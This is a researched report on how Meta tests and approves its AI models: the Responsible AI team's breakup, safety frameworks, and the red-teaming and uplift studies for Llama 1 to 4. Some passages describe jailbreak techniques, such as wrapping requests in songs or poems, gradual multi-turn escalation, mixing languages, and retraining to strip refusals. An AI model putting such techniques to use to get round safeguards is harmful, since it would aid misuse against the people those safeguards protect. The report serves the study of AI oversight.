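# Who reviews AI risk inside Meta: the Responsible AI team, Llama release decisions and automated risk review

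## The Llama models and Meta's two kinds of internal review

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops large language models, AI systems that learn from large collections of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Its best-known models are the Llama family, first released in 2023, which outside developers can download and run themselves. Since 2026 Meta has also built a family called Muse. Staff test each model for dangerous abilities before it leaves the company, and someone authorized to do so approves its release. A separate review checks new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for privacy and safety risks before they reach users, and since 2025 AI has done a growing part of that work. Meta has also published rules for handling the most serious risks of its models. Whether it follows them depends a good deal on who carries out the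 reviews and who can refuse to approve a release.

### Open weights

A language model's weights are the numerical parameters that it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A developer can keep a model closed, holding the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model through an app or a programming interface, or make it open-weight by publishing the weights for download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, classifies Llama 4 as open-weight. It does not count the Llama models as open source, although Meta uses that term. Meta publishes the code for running the models but not the code for training them, and its licence restricts what users may do. Meta (2023) told the organisers of the UK's AI Safety Summit that the Llama 2 licence included a list of prohibited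 uses.

Open weights let universities and small companies study and adapt leading models, which most of them could not afford to train because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They can tune a model for a minority language or for medical notes, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Sharing weights also lets outsiders look for flaws and assess the model for themselves. Meta (2025) gives this as a main argument for openness in the *Frontier AI Framework*, its first set of rules for catastrophic risk.

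A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. If Meta finds a dangerous fault in a closed model, it can block certain requests, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, send a corrected version to every user at once, or switch the model off. None of these measures works on a copy on someone else's computer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it and pass it on. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Outside researchers who discover a flaw after release may help Meta build a better successor, but Meta cannot make anyone install it.

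A mistaken approval therefore does more harm when the weights are public, so the tests before release need to be harder. Testers have to check both whether a model refuses to help with a weapon and what it can do if an attacker removes that refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities. Meta has accepted the point in principle. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 successor to its first framework, testers of a closed model consider attackers who try to trick it through its interface, while testers of an open-weight model must also consider attackers who train it further.

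Some precautions have to come even earlier. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, and Bengio and colleagues report that this can work ten times as well against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, though possibly with some loss of useful abilities. It is largely too late to do this once a finished model reaches the person who decides on its release.

People disagree about how much caution all this justifies. Some focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. On this view, releasing another set of weights changes little if equally capable ones are already on the internet. But a series of releases that each add a small, seemingly acceptable risk can raise the total a great deal. Marginal risk is also hard to estimate in advance, and if the estimate for an open-weight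 model proves too low, the developer cannot correct the mistake by withdrawing the model.

### Safety frameworks and adherence

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models for catastrophic risk and deciding on their release. Most frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or act without it. They rely largely on if-then commitments. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, it will guard the weights more closely, restrict who can use the model and monitor how they use it. Staff first measure what the model can do without safeguards and compare the result with a threshold. They then apply safeguards and assess the remaining risk, called residual risk.

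At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to each publish a safety framework. Meta therefore published the *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, and replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. Both documents cover only catastrophic outcomes, and Meta handles other risks through other procedures.

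Framework adherence means that a developer does what its framework says, as far as evidence can show. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish this compliance from adequacy, which is whether the rules and the way a company applies them are good enough to contain the risk. A company could fully comply with a weak framework, or publish a strict one and ignore it. Compliance and adequacy are harder to separate when the rules are loose. If a framework leaves a decision to the judgement of senior staff, almost any decision can count as compliance. Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power.

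Outsiders have trouble checking adherence because the people who apply a framework know far more about it than anyone else. Homewood and colleagues include in "anyone else" a company's own directors, senior managers and most of its employees. They sort the evidence that a reviewer might use into four kinds:

- structural information, on how a company intends to govern itself, such as public documents and organisation charts;
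- procedural information, on how it puts those intentions into practice, such as internal reports;
- operational information, on how staff carry out the procedures, for example from interviews;
- technical information, from the models, code and monitoring systems themselves.

The public mostly sees the first kind. By May 2025 two developers, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, but no standard external audit exists. Most frameworks are voluntary, although California's SB 53 now imposes transparency requirements on them. Promises alone may not be enough, since a study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

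### Release review and product review

In a model release review, Meta decides whether a model is safe to publish. The review covers the model itself and its abilities, and happens only when a new or substantially changed model is ready. Release authority here means the power to approve, delay or refuse a release, and who holds it has changed over time.

In a product risk review, Meta decides whether a feature of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp may launch, even if the feature contains no AI. Reviewers used to consider whether a change could violate users' privacy, harm minors, or worsen the spread of misleading or toxic content, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. Privacy review is the assessment that Meta must make of each new or modified product under a 2020 order from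 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Integrity review is Meta's internal assessment of whether a change could spread harmful content such as violence or falsehoods. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) uses the name Risk Review for the company-wide, AI-assisted programme that grew out of privacy review.

The two kinds of review differ greatly in volume. Meta releases a handful of major models, but according to its *Privacy progress update*, it reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, or more than 20,000 a year. That volume is an obvious reason to automate, and by May 2025 Meta was planning to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Errors also have different consequences. Meta can usually change or withdraw a feature that runs on its own servers, though it cannot undo harm already done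 to users.

The two processes also differ in their legal footing. A regulator oversees privacy review, and an independent third party assesses the privacy programme and a committee of Meta's board is briefed on that assessment at least once a quarter. The release frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Evidence about one process is therefore not evidence about the other. A plan to let software clear routine changes to Instagram does not show that software approves the release of a Llama or Muse model, nor does a well-staffed privacy programme show that anyone has tested a model's knowledge of biology.

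An AI model inside a Meta product goes through two reviews, one of the model and one of the feature that uses it. Meta's 2026 framework therefore includes both a procedure for approving models and a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company.

### The units involved

Several Meta groups with easily confused names have taken part in these reviews. The oldest is FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), a laboratory that has published research and models for more than a decade. In February 2023, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a product group for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) under chief product officer Chris Cox. The group's task was to train models for use in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

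The Responsible AI team (RAI) was Meta's central team for understanding and preventing harms from its AI systems. In October 2023 Meta told the UK summit's organisers that it continued to invest in the team's work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Meta broke up the team the following month. According to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), most of its members were to join the generative AI group, which built the products. RAI was separate from the Responsible Innovation team, which dealt with ethical concerns about Meta's products more generally. Meta had disbanded that team a year earlier, as Fortune (2022) reported from a Wall Street Journal story.

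Meta's product risk and compliance organisation is responsible for product reviews. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for product, leads its dozens of technical and non-technical teams. Meta also places privacy specialists within its product groups, and lawyers advise during reviews. When a new AI feature falls outside the existing internal requirements, senior specialists make the critical decisions, which then become requirements for later products.

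Meta reorganised its model builders again in 2025. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* describes an internal memo from May that divided the work between an AI products team, responsible for the Meta AI assistant and AI features in the apps, and an AGI Foundations unit, responsible for Llama. FAIR stayed separate. Later that year Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that now builds the Muse models and writes their preparedness reports. In these reports, Meta publishes a model's risk tests, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it.

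### Sources and timeline

Much of what the public knows about these changes comes from leaked documents and Meta's own statements. The breakup of RAI became public through an internal post that the technology news site The Information obtained, according to TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development*. Allyn and Bond also relied on internal documents, and on current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Such leaks are good evidence of what managers planned or announced to staff at the time, but weaker evidence of what happened next. Meta's published frameworks and privacy updates are authoritative on the procedures the company says it has, but they are structural information in Homewood and colleagues' sense, and the company has an interest in presenting them well. The table gives the kind of source for each event.

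| Date | Event | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Meta begins a large expansion of its privacy programme | Company statement |
| 2020 | A Federal Trade Commission order requires privacy review of new and modified products | Regulator's order |
| September 2022 | News emerges that Meta has disbanded its Responsible Innovation team | Press report |
| February 2023 | Zuckerberg announces the generative AI product group | Company announcement |
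| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 and signs voluntary AI commitments at the White House | Company statements |
| November 2023 | Meta breaks up the Responsible AI team | Leaked internal post |
| May 2024 | Meta signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | Public commitment |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes the *Frontier AI Framework* | Company document |
| May 2025 | NPR reports the plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments | Leaked documents, staff and company replies |
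| 2025 | Meta splits its AI teams in May and later forms Meta Superintelligence Labs | Leaked memo; company statements |
| March 2026 | Protti describes the AI-assisted Risk Review programme | Company statement |
| April 2026 | Meta publishes the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Company document |

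## The Responsible AI team and its breakup in November 2023

The Responsible AI team began as a response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, chief technology officer of Facebook (as Meta was then called), asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a group that would examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero Candela had built some of Facebook's first ad-targeting systems and then led the division that put machine learning into its products. His group, the Society and AI Lab (SAIL), started in April 2018 with five people. In 2020 it merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) gives the most detailed account of these years, based on interviews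 with the company's AI leaders and with current and former employees, many of them anonymous.

SAIL's early members planned to write guidelines for product teams, and hoped that the lab would eventually evaluate AI projects across the company and stop those that broke the guidelines. One early proposal to address political polarisation would have used software to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them by default, unless readers chose to reveal them. Former employees told Hao that such ideas received little funding because they did nothing for Facebook's growth, and many never got beyond the research stage.

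In the autumn of 2018, Donald Trump and other Republicans were accusing Facebook of suppressing conservative posts. On 20 September, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since SAIL's creation, and AI bias then became the lab's top priority. AI bias means that an algorithm treats some groups of people worse than others, for example by showing certain job advertisements to white users but not to minorities. The lab got more staff and a bigger budget, but a narrower remit. Even after the 2020 merger, the team had no mandate to change the recommendation systems that spread misinformation, and Hao found no other team that had one.

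Hao argues that executives favoured work on bias because it could ward off regulation without slowing growth. Facebook denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had built the team because it was the right thing to do and that several specialist teams shared the work on misinformation. Quiñonero Candela told Hao that his team could not feasibly study everything. The motive remains in dispute, but the company's own publications make the team's narrow remit fairly clear. When Facebook (2021) described its responsible AI work that June, it listed privacy, fairness, robustness, transparency and accountability, and mentioned no project by the team to change what the news feed promoted.

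### Tools and advice, without a veto

The team's best-known product was Fairness Flow, software that compares how well an AI model works for different groups of people. Facebook first showed it in May 2018, after trying it on the algorithm that recommended jobs to users. Engineers had compared the recommendations for men and women, and for people over and under 40. Quartz reported at the time that Facebook did not disclose whether it had found any bias.

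An engineer gives Fairness Flow a model's predictions, the correct answers and each person's group. The tool splits the data by group and calculates how accurate the model is for each, and whether it systematically scores one group too high or too low. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) explains a measurement that looks only at cases right at the cut-off for action. Suppose a filter removes every post that it scores above a certain level. If 80% of one group's posts at that level really break the rules, but only 60% of another group's do, the filter is removing the second group's posts on weaker grounds. The tool can also compare the decisions of ordinary human labellers with those of experts. It then separates the effect of one group's posts being harder to judge from the effect of labellers holding that group to a stricter standard.

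A gap between groups does not show whether a product is unfair or what to do about it. Bakalar and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, distinguished a product's goals, the policies that govern it and the way engineers implement them. Their measurements covered implementation. Product and policy staff had to choose which errors mattered most and who should bear them. Other staff also had to make the fixes. Engineers could retrain a faulty model and policy staff could rewrite a narrow rule, but only product leaders could find the resources to rethink a whole product.

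Product teams did not have to take the measurements. Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021) describes the tool as "currently optional" and leaves product teams to decide how to measure fairness, though the company hoped to require comprehensive assessments eventually. Facebook published this description less than three weeks after Hao's article, and VentureBeat read it as a reply to her, but it confirms her report that the tool was optional. Hao had also found that Facebook did not enforce its guidance on which definition of fairness to use, and that it still tied pay to growth and engagement (how much people use its apps).

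By June 2021 the team was offering product groups consultations with a panel of fairness experts, and some groups had begun to include its fairness criteria in their goals. The team had also started to design an impact assessment for AI products, which Facebook said it hoped would complement its existing launch reviews. This implies that the assessment was not yet part of those reviews. Fairness was already a criterion in privacy review, a separate process in which a reviewer could raise a fairness problem before launch. None of these documents gives the Responsible AI team the power to block a product.

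Another group at Facebook did block AI systems. Joel Kaplan, the head of global policy, had a team that checked whether misinformation-detection models affected conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's team once stopped a medical misinformation detector because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. This conflicted with the Responsible AI team's guidance, under which a fair model flags one side more often if that side posts more misinformation. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that it had a pattern of such interventions, and the account of the medical detector rests on one anonymous source. If it is accurate, Kaplan's team ignored the company's fairness guidance and had more power over the launch than the Responsible AI team, which wrote it.

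Government pressure could also bring about changes that the team could not secure through advice. In its January 2023 update on responsible AI, Meta (2023) described new datasets for testing bias, explanatory documents for AI systems, and a tool called the Variance Reduction System. The tool regularly compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the audience the advertiser selected. If the two differ widely in age, gender or estimated ethnicity, it adjusts delivery to narrow the gap, using group totals rather than individuals' characteristics. Meta developed the tool as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice, and product teams could not choose to ignore it as they could Fairness Flow.

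### The reorganisations of 2022

Quiñonero Candela left in 2021, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On 2 June 2022 Meta announced that it would break up the central AI organisation that included his former team. Most of the teams that applied AI to products moved to the product groups, and FAIR, the research laboratory, joined the research arm of Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division. Jerome Pesenti, who had led the central organisation and planned the change, left the company. In its announcement, Meta (2022) argued that a central organisation had found it hard to integrate its work deeply into products, and that giving product groups ownership of the systems would speed up their adoption of new technology.

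In June 2022, Responsible AI moved as a unit to Meta's Social Impact team rather than to one of the main product groups. The move separated it from the company's other AI specialists. In March 2023, Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, described its staff as more closely integrated with Meta's product design groups. Esteban Arcaute, the team's director, said at the time that responsible AI was still a priority.

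A second reorganisation that year involved the separate Responsible Innovation team, which Margaret Stewart, a design executive, had founded in 2018. In *Breadth & depth*, Stewart (2021) compared the team to a general practitioner who sees patients early and refers difficult cases to specialists. Its staff ran workshops where product designers met ethicists, outside experts and people a product might affect. They worked through ten topics, including safety, privacy, economic security and well-being. In one publicly reported case, they recommended that Facebook Dating not let users filter potential partners by race, according to PC Gamer, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Responsible Innovation did not clear launches either, and Stewart wrote that other teams, such as those responsible for privacy and safety, reviewed products before release.

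News came out in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded Responsible Innovation, a team of about two dozen people. Meta said that most would move to other jobs in the company but did not guarantee everyone a place (Taylor 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Eric Porterfield, a Meta spokesman, said that the company could make better use of them on teams devoted to particular issues, People Matters reported. Stewart wrote that she was "sad" about the change when she announced her own departure, according to Rappler. By March 2023 Meta was telling Bove that most former members still worked there, directly with product teams. This is better evidence than the September promise, but it also comes from the company, and nobody has published an account of what those people were able to change in their new jobs.

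### The breakup of November 2023

Meta laid off some members of the Responsible AI team earlier in 2023, before breaking it up in November, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, which describes the November reorganisation as affecting "what remains" of the team. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* also mentions a series of earlier shake-ups.

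On Saturday 18 November 2023, The Information reported that Meta was splitting up the team, citing an internal post. Reuters also reported this the same day. Most members were to join the generative AI product group that Zuckerberg had announced in February. The others were to join the AI infrastructure unit, which Verdict said builds the systems and tools that Meta's engineers use to develop and run AI products. The reports describe transfers and do not mention new layoffs.

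Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, confirmed the change. He said that Meta would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI development and that the reorganisation would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". He added that former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company from their new teams. In his published remarks, he did not explain who would coordinate that work or settle disagreements between former members and product managers.

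The team's size when Meta broke it up is uncertain. TechTarget, The Decoder and Verdict give no headcount, and none of them quotes a former member. The only firm figure is from 2018, when the team had five people. Sixteen people signed the 2021 fairness paper, but some of them may not have belonged to the team. It is therefore impossible to say how much expertise Meta moved in November 2023 and how much it had already lost through layoffs. Meta rearranged its AI teams again in May 2025, which also makes it hard to trace where the members went.

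### Whether the team had approved Llama releases

Some reactions to the breakup credited the team with more power than it had. International Business Times' *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reproduced a social media post saying the team had "regulated the safety" of Meta's AI ventures. Readers could easily infer from this that Meta had abolished the body that approved Llama releases.

The public evidence does not support that claim. In 2021 the team advised product groups and supplied tools that they could decline to use. Since SAIL's first months there had been hope that the team would one day stop projects, but Hao's reporting and Facebook's own posts both indicate that this had not happened three years later. In 2022 the team moved to Social Impact, while FAIR, which published research models, moved to a different part of the company. Meta's January 2023 update, which Arcaute signed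 with the head of FAIR, appeared weeks before the first Llama release. It mentions the documentation that accompanied earlier language models but no role for the Responsible AI team in deciding whether to release one.

The team may still have had some influence. Its members may have helped to test or document Llama models, and an internal document might still show that executives asked for its agreement. But testing a model is a different job from approving its release, and no known source shows that the team had the authority to approve or block releases. In November 2023, Meta broke up the one central group whose job was to study harms from AI across the company, and which might have gained that authority later.

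### Embedded and separate reviewers

Meta's case for the change is that people who look for harms work better inside the teams that build products. They see a design while engineers can still change it easily, and they learn enough about the system to propose changes that will work. A central team of a few dozen people also cannot follow thousands of models. Porterfield made this argument in 2022, when he said that work on responsible design was "more of a priority than ever" and that Meta was expanding it by placing experts in product areas, according to APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that he saw some logic in moving ethics staff closer to engineers, since each side would learn the other's goals and constraints.

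Meta's own history offers some support for this view. In 2021 the Responsible AI team was trying to introduce model cards, short standard documents that describe what a model does and where it performs badly. Facebook reported that Instagram's Equity team had made the most progress. That team was already attaching the cards to Instagram's systems for detecting harmful content and aimed to cover every Instagram model by the end of 2022. The central Responsible AI team, meanwhile, had an optional tool and a good deal of unused research. Still, this is one example, and it concerns paperwork that was unlikely to delay a product or reduce its audience.

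The argument for a separate team is that it can give its staff some protection from pressure when a finding threatens a launch. An embedded reviewer usually answers to a manager whose success depends on shipping the product, and who may also decide the reviewer's pay and promotion. Hao's sources said employees at Facebook learned to drop projects that met resistance from above because their performance reviews depended on completing projects. A separate team can also notice that several products share a fault, and it gives an engineer anywhere in the company an obvious place to take a concern. Schroepfer, explaining to Hao why he had created a central team, said product teams would take on more of the work as a field matured, but the company would still need a central team to keep up with the latest research.

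The Responsible AI team was separate from the product groups but not independent. Zuckerberg set its main priority, and it depended on executives for its budget and on product teams to use its tools. If Hao's account of Kaplan's team is right, even being outside the product groups and having real power over launches did not guarantee good decisions. To be independent, the Responsible AI team would have needed a protected remit and a right to be heard before launch, and there is no sign that it had either. Its breakup probably reduced oversight less than many headlines suggested, because it had so little formal power.

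Companies can also combine the two arrangements. Kompella recommends placing ethics staff with engineers during development while keeping a separate layer for risk, legal and compliance oversight. Microsoft did roughly this in early 2023. It eliminated its ethics and society team, moving some members to product groups and laying off others, but kept an Office of Responsible AI that sets rules for the whole company. Bove reports that the ethics team also faced commercial pressure. In a leaked recording, Microsoft executives told the team that the company's leaders wanted OpenAI's technology in its products as fast as possible.

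Meta had a separate privacy review for its products, backed by a legal order, although it cut more than 100 risk staff in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). The arrangement for reviewing its AI models was much less clear. In November 2023, Meta had not yet published a safety framework, and most of the people who had studied AI harms for the whole company were joining the group that built its generative AI products.

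## Who tested and approved Llama 1 to Llama 4

Meta released four generations of Llama between February 2023 and April 2025. Its own staff ran most of the safety tests, and it published a good deal about how they tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. It is much harder to establish who approved each release. A senior colleague has said publicly that Mark Zuckerberg decided to release Llama 2, and press reports suggest that he also made the decision behind Llama 1. There is no public record of who approved Llama 3 or Llama 4.

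### Llama 1 and the leak

FAIR built the first Llama in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta announced it in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. The licence ruled out commercial use, as *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes.

The researchers who built Llama 1 also tested it on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and reported the results in *LLaMA* (2023). In one benchmark, the model completed about 100,000 short texts, and an outside program scored each completion for toxicity from 0 to 1. The largest version averaged 0.128, which rose to 0.141 when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion. Other benchmarks measured social stereotypes, such as assumptions about which jobs women do, and how often the model repeated common falsehoods. On the falsehoods test,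 the largest version answered 57% of the questions truthfully, about twice the rate of OpenAI's older GPT-3.

The researchers wrote that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". They did not report any red teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output.

Before the release, executives argued about whether to make the model open. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in early 2023 that Meta release it openly, according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*. Meta's legal and policy teams objected that people with bad intentions could get the technology and that Meta would be blamed, The New York Times (2023) reported. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told Zuckerberg that open release could attract regulators already watching the company. At a meeting in late January, Zuckerberg told executives that he had made his decision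 and would reorganise parts of Meta.

This account is the closest thing to a record of approval for Llama 1. It relies partly on unnamed sources and concerns Meta's strategy on open AI. The reported objections were about politics and misuse in general, and the account does not establish whether anyone reviewed the test results before Meta released the weights.

The restriction to approved researchers failed within days of the announcement, when the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent and the message board 4chan, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. Anyone could then use it without Meta's permission.

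On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They accepted that open models can help researchers find and fix flaws. But they thought Meta should have known that the weights would spread, and wrote that the company "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before release. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while Llama complied.

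The letter gave Meta until 15 June to answer the senators' questions. They asked what risk assessments Meta had made of a possible leak, how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whom it had consulted inside and outside the company, and how it had decided to release the model. Other questions were whether Meta had any guidelines on when a model should stay private, and whether it could publish a document like OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment to the press but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

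The senators' charge is stronger on misuse, but it goes too far if it means that Meta tested nothing. The published tests covered toxic language, stereotypes and falsehoods, and the senators acknowledged the measurements of bias. None of these tests measured how much the model could help a fraudster or a hacker, though Meta may have assessed this internally without publishing the results. The comparison with ChatGPT is uneven, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for that kind of help and Meta had not trained Llama 1 to do so. Still, Meta chose to distribute the weights without that training.

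Zuckerberg defended openness after the leak, at an internal meeting and in a podcast interview. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI and plans to keep it*, he argued that current systems were too limited to justify keeping them closed, but accepted that superintelligent AI would require a rethink. Six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 to the public and allowed commercial use.

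### Llama 2: a large red team and a delayed model

By then, development had moved out of the research laboratory. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) give their affiliation in *Llama 2* as GenAI, the product group under Chris Cox. They thank the group's executive team, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri, and four members of the original Llama team who helped start the work.

More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Among them were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and responsible AI. Each person joined a subteam focused on one kind of harm, such as human trafficking, or one method of attack, such as long conversations. The organisers gave them definitions of the risks and only a few examples. The testers then tried to get harmful answers from the model and rated each conversation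 on a five-point scale. Engineers used the results to train the next version, which the testers then attacked.

One tester found that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got early versions to produce content they otherwise withheld. Others hid harmful requests in positive, encouraging language.

To track progress, the team counted how many prompts per hour each person wrote that led to a violating answer. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Each new version also rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. The training made the model harder to attack in the ways the testers tried, but at the final rate an expert working a full day would still succeed three or four times.

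The team also tested whether the models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call the findings "marginal" and say they were mitigated, but do not publish the method, the number of testers or any scores for these tests.

In a separate exercise, three raters judged each model's answers to nearly 2,000 hostile prompts, and the team counted an answer as a violation if most of them marked it unsafe. Llama 2-Chat, the version tuned for conversation, produced violations about as often as ChatGPT or less often. The team warned that the content standards used for the ratings probably favoured its own model.

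These results are a poor guide to the untuned base models, which Meta released at the same time. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful language about different social groups, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Meta had deliberately left toxic material in the training data, partly so that developers could adapt the models to tasks such as detecting hate speech. It told developers to add safety tuning first but had no way to make them do so, and anyone who wanted a Llama 2 model without the chat version's refusals could download one from Meta.

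Meta trained a Llama model with 34 billion parameters and reported its test scores, but delayed its release because the team had not had enough time to red-team it. This is the clearest public case of incomplete safety testing holding up a Llama release. Touvron and colleagues do not say who made that decision.

Llama 2's developers also followed Meta's standard privacy and legal reviews for each dataset used in training. These reviews covered the data and were separate from the tests of the model's abilities.

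The Responsible AI team still existed in July 2023, and some of its expertise reached the Llama 2 project. The red team included responsible AI specialists, and the Llama 2 paper thanks Esteban Arcaute, who had been the Responsible AI team's director that March, among a group who gave product and technical organisation support. The paper does not describe a formal review by his team. It names 21 red-team organisers, four of whom are also listed as authors, so the groups that built and tested the model partly overlapped.

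The best evidence about approval comes from interviews in Fortune (2024). Meta's leaders were deadlocked over whether to release Llama 2 openly, because two earlier open releases had drawn criticism from scientists and senators. Al-Dahle recalled that Zuckerberg spoke to supporters, opponents and people who were undecided. LeCun said that Zuckerberg then made the final decision, saying "Okay, we're just going to do it."

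LeCun was in a position to know and spoke under his own name, but he had argued for openness from the start and was describing a decision more than a year old. He identified Zuckerberg as the person who decided but did not say what evidence Zuckerberg used. Zuckerberg might have studied the red-team results closely or relied on a colleague's assurance that they were good enough.

### Llama 3 and the tests for dangerous help

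Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. Llama 3.1 followed in July and included a model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the generation, credits a "Llama Team" within the company's AI organisation. Al-Dahle, by then Meta's head of generative AI, was a core contributor, meaning he worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration. All the paper's results are for the 3.1 models, so it does not document the tests Meta ran before the April release.

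The Llama 3 red team consisted of experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning, responsible AI and integrity, along with content specialists who knew particular languages and countries. Other experts from inside and outside Meta helped test for the most serious risks. The Llama 3 paper gives no headcount, unlike the Llama 2 paper. The testers found that long conversations led to more harmful answers than single questions, especially when a user began with something harmless and gradually asked for worse. Mixing several languages in one prompt also made the model less likely to refuse.

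Meta measured how often a model answered requests it should have refused and how often it refused harmless ones, using its own collection of more than 4,000 prompts for each language or ability. The team compared Llama with rival systems but did not name them, saying that outsiders could not reproduce tests built on internal data.

Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that checks what users ask and what Llama answers. In English, this filter cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. Companies that run Llama on their own servers decide for themselves whether to use it.

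The most important additions were two studies of uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker beyond existing resources such as web search. For the cyberattack study, Meta recruited 62 internal volunteers, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each attempted a simulated hacking challenge with internet access, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither group completed significantly more of the attack with the model's help.

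All the volunteers did the first challenge without the model and the second with it, which makes the result a little harder to interpret. Practice could have exaggerated the model's benefit, and tiredness could have hidden it. Giving half the volunteers the model first would have dealt with both problems.

Meta also tested whether the models could carry out a ransomware attack by themselves. It let them issue commands on one virtual computer and try to break into another that had known weaknesses. The 70-billion-parameter model had 20 attempts and the larger one had 23. Both could find open ports and network services and were moderately good at identifying vulnerabilities, but every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed.

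In the study of chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver a dangerous agent. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The rest also had a Llama 3 model with web search, tools for running calculations and code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

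Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, chance of success and ability to avoid detection. They reconciled their judgements through a structured process before the team calculated final scores. The plans written with Llama's help were not significantly better. This held for each of the two larger models and for each type of scenario, chemical and biological. Meta concluded that the release had a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

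This was a much more serious test than the Llama 2 paper reported in its single sentence on weapons. The use of tools mattered because a real attacker would have them too. But the paper describing this test does not state how many people took part or how large the measured differences were. The researchers had checked in a preliminary study that their sample would be big enough, but without those figures an outsider cannot tell how large an effect the main study might have missed.

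The tests also dealt poorly with the risk of malicious retraining. The red team focused on prompt attacks, which it considered the most realistic. The description of the weapons study does not mention testing a version retrained to comply with every request. If the model refused some of the participants' questions, the study would have understated how much it could help an attacker who had removed those refusals. The findings apply only to models from 2024 and don't show what newer ones can do.

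For some other evaluations, Meta separated testers from developers. Only a small group of researchers who had not helped build the model could run the tests in which people compared its answers with those of rival models, or see the material used in them. The paper describes no such rule for safety testing.

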